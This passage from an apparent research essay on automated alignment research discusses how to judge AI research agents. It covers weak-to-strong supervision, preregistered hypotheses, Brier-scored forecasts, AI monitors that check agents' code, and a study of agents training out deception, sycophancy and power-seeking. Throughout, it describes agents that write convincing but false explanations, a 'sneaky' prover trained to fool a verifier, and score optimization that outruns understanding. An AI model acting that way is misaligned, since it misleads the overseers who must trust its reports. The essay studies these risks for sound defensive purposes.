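The errors may also be correlated, because agents share training data and often the same weights. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each would have had a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all would miss the danger if it were false, the chance is at least 10%. Several of the April methods depend on the student's existing knowledge being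 right, so success with all of them would be less reassuring than the number of methods suggests.

Science usually corrects its errors over time. Physicists, for example, gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium they had believed carried light, after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because the first clear sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

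Their argument also gives reason to doubt explanations that agents write. An agent can write a convincing explanation as easily as it can produce a method that scores well, and reviewers may approve the explanation for the wrong reasons. An explanation adds to trust only if it makes predictions that could fail and somebody tests them.

Wen and colleagues raise a related concern about "alien science". They report that, so far, understanding and verifying their agents' methods has taken much less time than inventing them would have. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if researchers reward agents only for results. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing".

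One proposal is to train agents to make their work legible, which could help as long as people can tell whether a clear explanation is also correct. If people reward whatever they find easy to follow, agents may learn to write simple explanations that leave out the real reason a method works.

### How much understanding would be enough

Overseers can use weak supervision without a complete theory of neural networks. A partial explanation of why it works can be enough for some decisions, especially if it identifies a condition that they can check without gold labels.

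A decision not to use a method is the easiest to support, because it only requires showing that a condition the method needs is not met. Weak margins like those on Sonnet 4 would be reason enough not to use EM Posterior.

To rely on a method, we need a condition that ensures it works, and candidate conditions are much harder to find. Burns and colleagues suggest three properties that the right answers should have: they should differ from the teacher's answers where the teacher is wrong, come naturally to the student, and be consistent with one another. An overseer can measure consistency and how much the student disagrees with the teacher, but not whether it disagrees where the teacher is wrong.

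A student could look good on all three counts and still fall short if it has learned to answer as a careful human expert would. It disagrees with a non-expert teacher, often correctly. Its answers are consistent, and imitating experts comes naturally to a model trained on their writing. But on a question where the experts are wrong and the student knows better, it gives the experts' answer.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to justify relying on an easier task as a stand-in for a harder one. Researchers can learn enough about generalization to predict when success on the easier task carries over to the harder one, or they can improve people's ability to judge the harder task directly. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Evaluating the process becomes more important as people get worse at evaluating the work, and he describes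 it as a problem of understanding how an AI will generalize.

For weak supervision, a useful partial result might be a condition that can be checked without labels and has correctly predicted both successes and failures. How many tests it would need depends on the stakes. If a method beat its teacher on all 20 datasets that met the condition, its failure rate on similar datasets could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 successes in a row.

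Even then, the limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample. A mechanistic hypothesis lets researchers choose harder cases, such as human teachers who share a misconception, or knowledge that the student gained without reading human answers. If the condition still predicted the results in those cases, which involve the two changes that Burns and colleagues warned about, an overseer would have a much better reason to trust it on a task that nobody can check.

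## Requiring hypotheses and ablations alongside scores

The April agents submitted answers to test questions and received a PGR. Whoever runs such agents could also require a hypothesis about why the method works, written before the agent sees the results, and at least one setting where the method should fail. The agent would then run ablations and controls that could disprove the hypothesis, and its predictions would be scored separately from the method.

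Fixing a hypothesis in advance is technically easy. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an evaluation whose plan included a hash of every file in the system (a short code that changes if the file does). After seeing three of the five planned runs, the researchers amended the plan to count an earlier pilot as the first run, and they reported the change. Researchers can still change a frozen plan, but readers can tell when they changed it and which results they had already seen.

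Few research agents work this way. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the steps current systems most often leave out are registering the main comparison in advance, checking that an experiment is large enough to detect the effect, and disclosing every test they tried. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a preregistration template for studies of how agents behave and asks conferences, journals and funders to make it standard.

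*Pro² Agent* (2026) describes a research system that attaches an expected gain to each hypothesis and counts the hypothesis as supported only if the experiment reaches that gain. But a method can reach its expected gain for a reason other than the one stated. An agent could also set the expected gain very low. If it expects 0.02 and gets 0.30, the hypothesis passes even though the agent badly misjudged the effect.

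Asking for probabilities avoids the second problem. Suppose an agent gives a probability p that some result will occur. Its Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is t, the expected score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p²

The slope of the expected score in p is 2(p − t), so the score is lowest when p equals t. The agent does best by giving the probability it believes.

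An agent could still do well by predicting what everybody expects, for instance that a student trained on random labels will do badly. Someone else should therefore choose at least some of the tests. Evaluators should also compare the agent's forecasts with those of a second agent that has seen the method's code and score but not the hypothesis. If the second agent forecasts just as well, the hypothesis did not improve the first agent's forecasts.

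### A sample report for EM Posterior

A report on EM Posterior could state the hypothesis that the method works because the untrained student is usually right when it is confident enough to overturn a weak label. If the method changes a share f of the labels, and a share q of those changes are correct, label accuracy changes by f × (2q − 1). If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the method changes 20% of its labels, a q of 0.8 raises label accuracy to 82%. A q of 0.4 lowers it to 66%, so the method should do harm in that case.

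The report would then list tests that nobody has run yet, with a forecast for each. The probabilities here are invented.

| Test | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On chat, use a misleading prompt so that most label changes are wrong | The student does worse than after plain training on the weak labels | 0.8 |
| On chat, divide all the student's margins by ten | PGR is within 0.10 of plain training | 0.6 |
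| On chat, train on the student's prior without any weak labels | PGR is at least 0.10 below the full method's | 0.7 |
| On five new datasets, check 50 label changes each against gold labels | The method beats plain training wherever at least 70% of the checked changes are right | 0.7 |

If the second forecast fails and the others hold, the average Brier score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 4, or about 0.15. An agent that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

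The second test uses a small model to recreate the weak margins that Wen and colleagues blame for the result on Claude Sonnet 4. The forecast could easily fail, because when the student's priors are all close to 0.5, the share of "yes" labels determines only the sum of the teacher's true-positive and false-positive rates. Rates of 0.7 and 0.3 then fit the labels no better than 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pair would reverse every label. An agent that had to write down this forecast might notice the problem before running anything.

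The report should also list the chat and Sonnet 4 results that came before the hypothesis, because they can't count as successful predictions. Readers would need the number of variants the agent tried and submitted, because it affects how much of the 0.78 could be luck.

Finally, the report would specify when not to use the method. One rule might be to avoid it if it changes fewer than 5% of the labels, or if nobody can check a sample of the changes. The second condition rules out the superhuman tasks that weak supervision is meant for, unless researchers find a substitute for the check through further tests.

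### The August 2026 study

The follow-up study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this requirement in practice. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained ten faults out of small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, invented facts, leaks of private information and power-seeking. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Its score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored 0. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

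According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also usually improved behaviour in automated audits, which the researchers ran with Petri, an open-source tool.

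This is better evidence of transfer than the April search produced, but the unseen benchmarks were deliberately similar to the ones the agents optimized. Chen and colleagues regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms. The unseen deception benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the optimized one, in new scenarios, so success on it doesn't show that a method would stop the other kind of lying.

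The check on general ability was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With only 200 test prompts, drops of that size were within the margin of error, so the methods passed. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

An experiment in the appendix suggests that a high score stops being informative at some point. For two of the faults, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard and rated them from 1 (safest) to 10.

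| Fault | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

(Prompt injection means following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing.) Almost all of the gain came from moving from the bottom to the median. With only four methods per fault, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether improvement stops there or just slows down. If it stops, people would need information other than the score to decide which of the better methods to trust.

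For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. But the human researchers couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents had about 150 tries, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

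The headline figures for deception make the agents' lead over the researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 85% comes from the agents' best methods and the 20% is the average of the human proposals. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, against all ten faults at once. This training closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 optimized directly for this measure, whereas Anthropic's production training has to serve many other purposes.

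Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and covers only faults that people can already measure. The later version also changes "preserves general capability" to "largely preserves" and calls the human methods "one-shot methods". The results are the same, and the new wording fits them better.

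### Frozen descriptions and untested motivations

Before training, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" about its method, covering the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system froze the text before the agent saw a score and published it unchanged with the result.

One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden steps, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out something needed to reproduce the run. Any later edit to the code required new approval.

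This is a strong check on whether the description is accurate, but it doesn't test whether the motivation is correct. The required sections don't include a predicted failure, and the monitor could approve a method whose code matches its description but which works for a different reason than the one stated.

The mini-paper for the best deception method shows what a test could look like. Models sometimes go along with a false statement in a passage they are continuing. The agent trained the model on pairs of passages that differed only in whether one statement was true. The model had to continue the true passage and correct the false one. According to the mini-paper, this training forces the model to respond to truth instead of contradicting whatever it reads.

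The model might instead have learned to spot particular kinds of mismatch, since the agent made its false statements by mixing up short lists of capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents. Researchers could test this explanation by planting other kinds of falsehood. The gains on the unseen benchmark are evidence against its narrowest version, but they don't show that the paired passages caused the improvement. Researchers could also leave out the true passages. If the stated motivation for including them is right, the model will then start contradicting true statements.

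No experiment in the appendix tests a mini-paper's motivation in this way. The one that restricted the training objective comes closest, but it compares whole searches and doesn't show why any particular method worked.

Freezing the explanation only prevents an agent from rewriting it after seeing the new result. An agent writing its hundredth mini-paper has seen the earlier methods' scores and can still fit its motivation to them. A forecast about an untested dataset would be harder to fit in advance.

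### Explanations that are convincing and false

Requiring explanations could backfire if agents write plausible but unsound ones. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, ran 28 trials in which a coding agent had to distinguish two particles, muons and electrons, by when their light reached a simulated detector in ice. In seven trials, the agent got a result that held up on its own data but defended it with physics that the data contradicted or that it had extended to untested conditions.

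Three agents noticed that early light matters, but mistakenly defined "early" as roughly the first quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this gave 92% early light for electrons and 69% for muons, which the agents attributed to electrons producing a sharper first flash. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave 17% for electrons and 37% for muons, so the sharper flash came from the muons. At 25 metres, the agents' measure no longer separated the two particles.

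Agents are also weak at finding mechanisms. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses from data, the best agent's accuracy was 22.7 points below that of a reference hypothesis on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Written scientific guidance sped up some agents but didn't consistently improve the hypotheses.

The explanation itself should earn no credit. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly look for ways a claim can fail. Eulig proposes moving the experiment one step outside the conditions the agent tested, which exposes claims that are too general. Detecting the other false explanations took a second check, which required somebody to already know the right measure. For a weak-to-strong method, the first check means trying a neighbouring dataset that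 has gold labels.

### Costs in performance, computing and reading

In Wen and colleagues' development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. This is a reason not to prescribe the order of work, but it is only weak evidence against asking for a hypothesis and tests at the end, since the freer agents were already testing their assumptions.

The August agents had to write a mini-paper before every training run, and their scores still rose on all ten faults. Chen and colleagues didn't run agents without mini-papers for comparison, so the requirement may have slowed the agents down. In *The Agentic Scientist*, each cycle also starts with a falsifiable hypothesis, but a new program replaces the best one only if it gets a higher score. A separate check covers whether the agent carried out its plan. An arrangement like this barely constrains the search, and for the same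 reason the hypothesis does little to improve it.

Running ablations and controls on every method would take a lot of compute. Training the 1,601 August methods once, at half an hour each, took about 800 GPU-hours. Ten further runs per method would add about 8,000. Limiting those runs to the top three methods for each fault, 30 in all, would add only 150 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the compute used for the original training.

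Testing only the finalists also saves reviewers time. At 15 minutes per mini-paper, reading all 1,601 would take about 400 hours, while reading 30 would take 7.5. *The Agentic Scientist* already limits ablations to the selected program. After the search ends, one agent proposes the ablations, each with its own hypothesis, and another rejects any that change more than one thing.

If researchers test only the finalists, they can't learn whether the hypotheses distinguish methods that transfer from methods that don't. Testing 30 other methods, chosen at random, would help but would take another 150 GPU-hours. Every agent should still write a short hypothesis and forecast before it sees its score, because these take little effort and nobody knows yet which methods will be finalists.

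AI reviewers could read everything, but they may not judge well enough. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. They estimate that another researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

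The researchers reached even that level of agreement only after discussion and filtering. Estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed their disagreements in pairs. Keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about after the discussion raised it to 68%, and dropping pairs of proposals with similar ratings raised it further. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than skill at picking research that works.

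Polished writing may mislead reviewers of either kind. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. A forecast with a numerical score is useful here because checking it takes an experiment and some arithmetic, and good writing doesn't affect the result.

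### Legibility, rationales and compression

Another remedy is the legibility training that Wen and colleagues suggest. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did. Training alternated between the two models, so the verifier was repeatedly trained on new kinds of misleading solutions.

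As training progressed, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had learned to convince a small model rather than people. They also got worse at judging the sneaky ones. The prover that wrote clearer solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

The training required known answers. For research reports, the equivalent would be a large set of methods already tested on new datasets and models, so the verifier could learn which reports to believe. Without such a set, rewarding agents for convincing reports would train them in something close to the sneaky role.

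Legibility is also less useful for verifying a training method than for verifying a solution to a mathematics problem. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, since a legible solution lets the reader check the answer however the model arrived at it. A reader can confirm a mathematical result by checking every step of its proof. Checking every line of EM Posterior shows what the method does, but not whether the student's confident answers will be right on the next dataset.

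In 2021, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that any plan for training a safe AI system should come with a "training story". *How the frame of training stories improves my thinking* summarizes the story as a training goal, which describes the desired model, and a training rationale, which explains why the training should produce that model. Others can then criticize each part separately.

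For weak-to-strong supervision, the goal might be a student that gives the answer it has most reason to think is correct. A different student, one that gives the answer a careful human expert would give, could get the same PGR on any test that experts wrote. A rationale for EM Posterior would have to explain why training on corrected labels produces the first kind of student. The hypothesis in the sample report doesn't explain this, because it concerns only whether the labels are right. A reporting rule could therefore also require a stated goal and a test on which the two students would answer differently. Hubinger's format by itself requires an argument, which a persuasive agent could supply without running any experiments.

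Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to reduce how much people have to read. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new outputs. A second agent would see only those outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would be the score. They suggest training agents on this score but haven't tried it.

For the August study, this could mean replacing hundreds of mini-papers on one fault with two or three pages on what made methods succeed. A correct mechanistic hypothesis should do well at this, because one condition can predict the results of many experiments. But a shared mistake could also do well. If every study assumes that a benchmark measures honesty when it measures caution, a summary that repeats the assumption will predict the studies' conclusions very well. Scoring the summary on later experiments would be safer, preferably ones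 that use a different measure of honesty.

### Whether the requirement would improve transfer

No published experiment seems to have measured whether agents that must explain and test their methods find ones that transfer better than those found by agents that only have to raise a score. The closest evidence is from Eulig's study, in which three of the five agents with an open-ended task defended a result with false physics. None of the five did so when they had to follow five steps, including challenging their own conclusions.

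If the steps made no difference, all three cases would still fall in the open-ended group one time in 12. The structured task also fixed the distances to include 25 metres, where the faulty measure stops working, so these agents might have noticed the problem anyway. Three of them based their result on the number of photons and offered no mechanism for it, so they couldn't be marked as giving a false one. The steps didn't solve the original problem either, as only one of the five agents chose a measure of early light, and its time window was too wide.

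A proper test would randomly assign teams of agents to search with or without the requirement. Both groups would get the same total compute, so teams without the requirement could search more while the others ran ablations. The outcome would be PGR on datasets and model pairs that neither group had seen. A third group that writes hypotheses but doesn't test them would show whether the writing alone helps.

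If the transferred PGR varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an improvement of 0.20 with 80% probability would take about ten teams per group. At the April price of $18,000 per team, two groups would cost $360,000. Detecting an improvement of 0.10 would take about 36 teams per group and cost around $1.3 million, though shorter searches on smaller models would be cheaper.

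An easier first attempt could use the August mini-papers. An agent that hasn't seen the results could turn each frozen motivation into a forecast about a new dataset or a larger model, and researchers could then test the forecasts for pairs of methods with similar scores. If the methods whose forecasts came true on one set of tests also transferred better on a second set, the hypotheses would contain information that the scores lack. This would show whether hypotheses help people choose among existing methods, but not whether requiring hypotheses makes agents find better ones.
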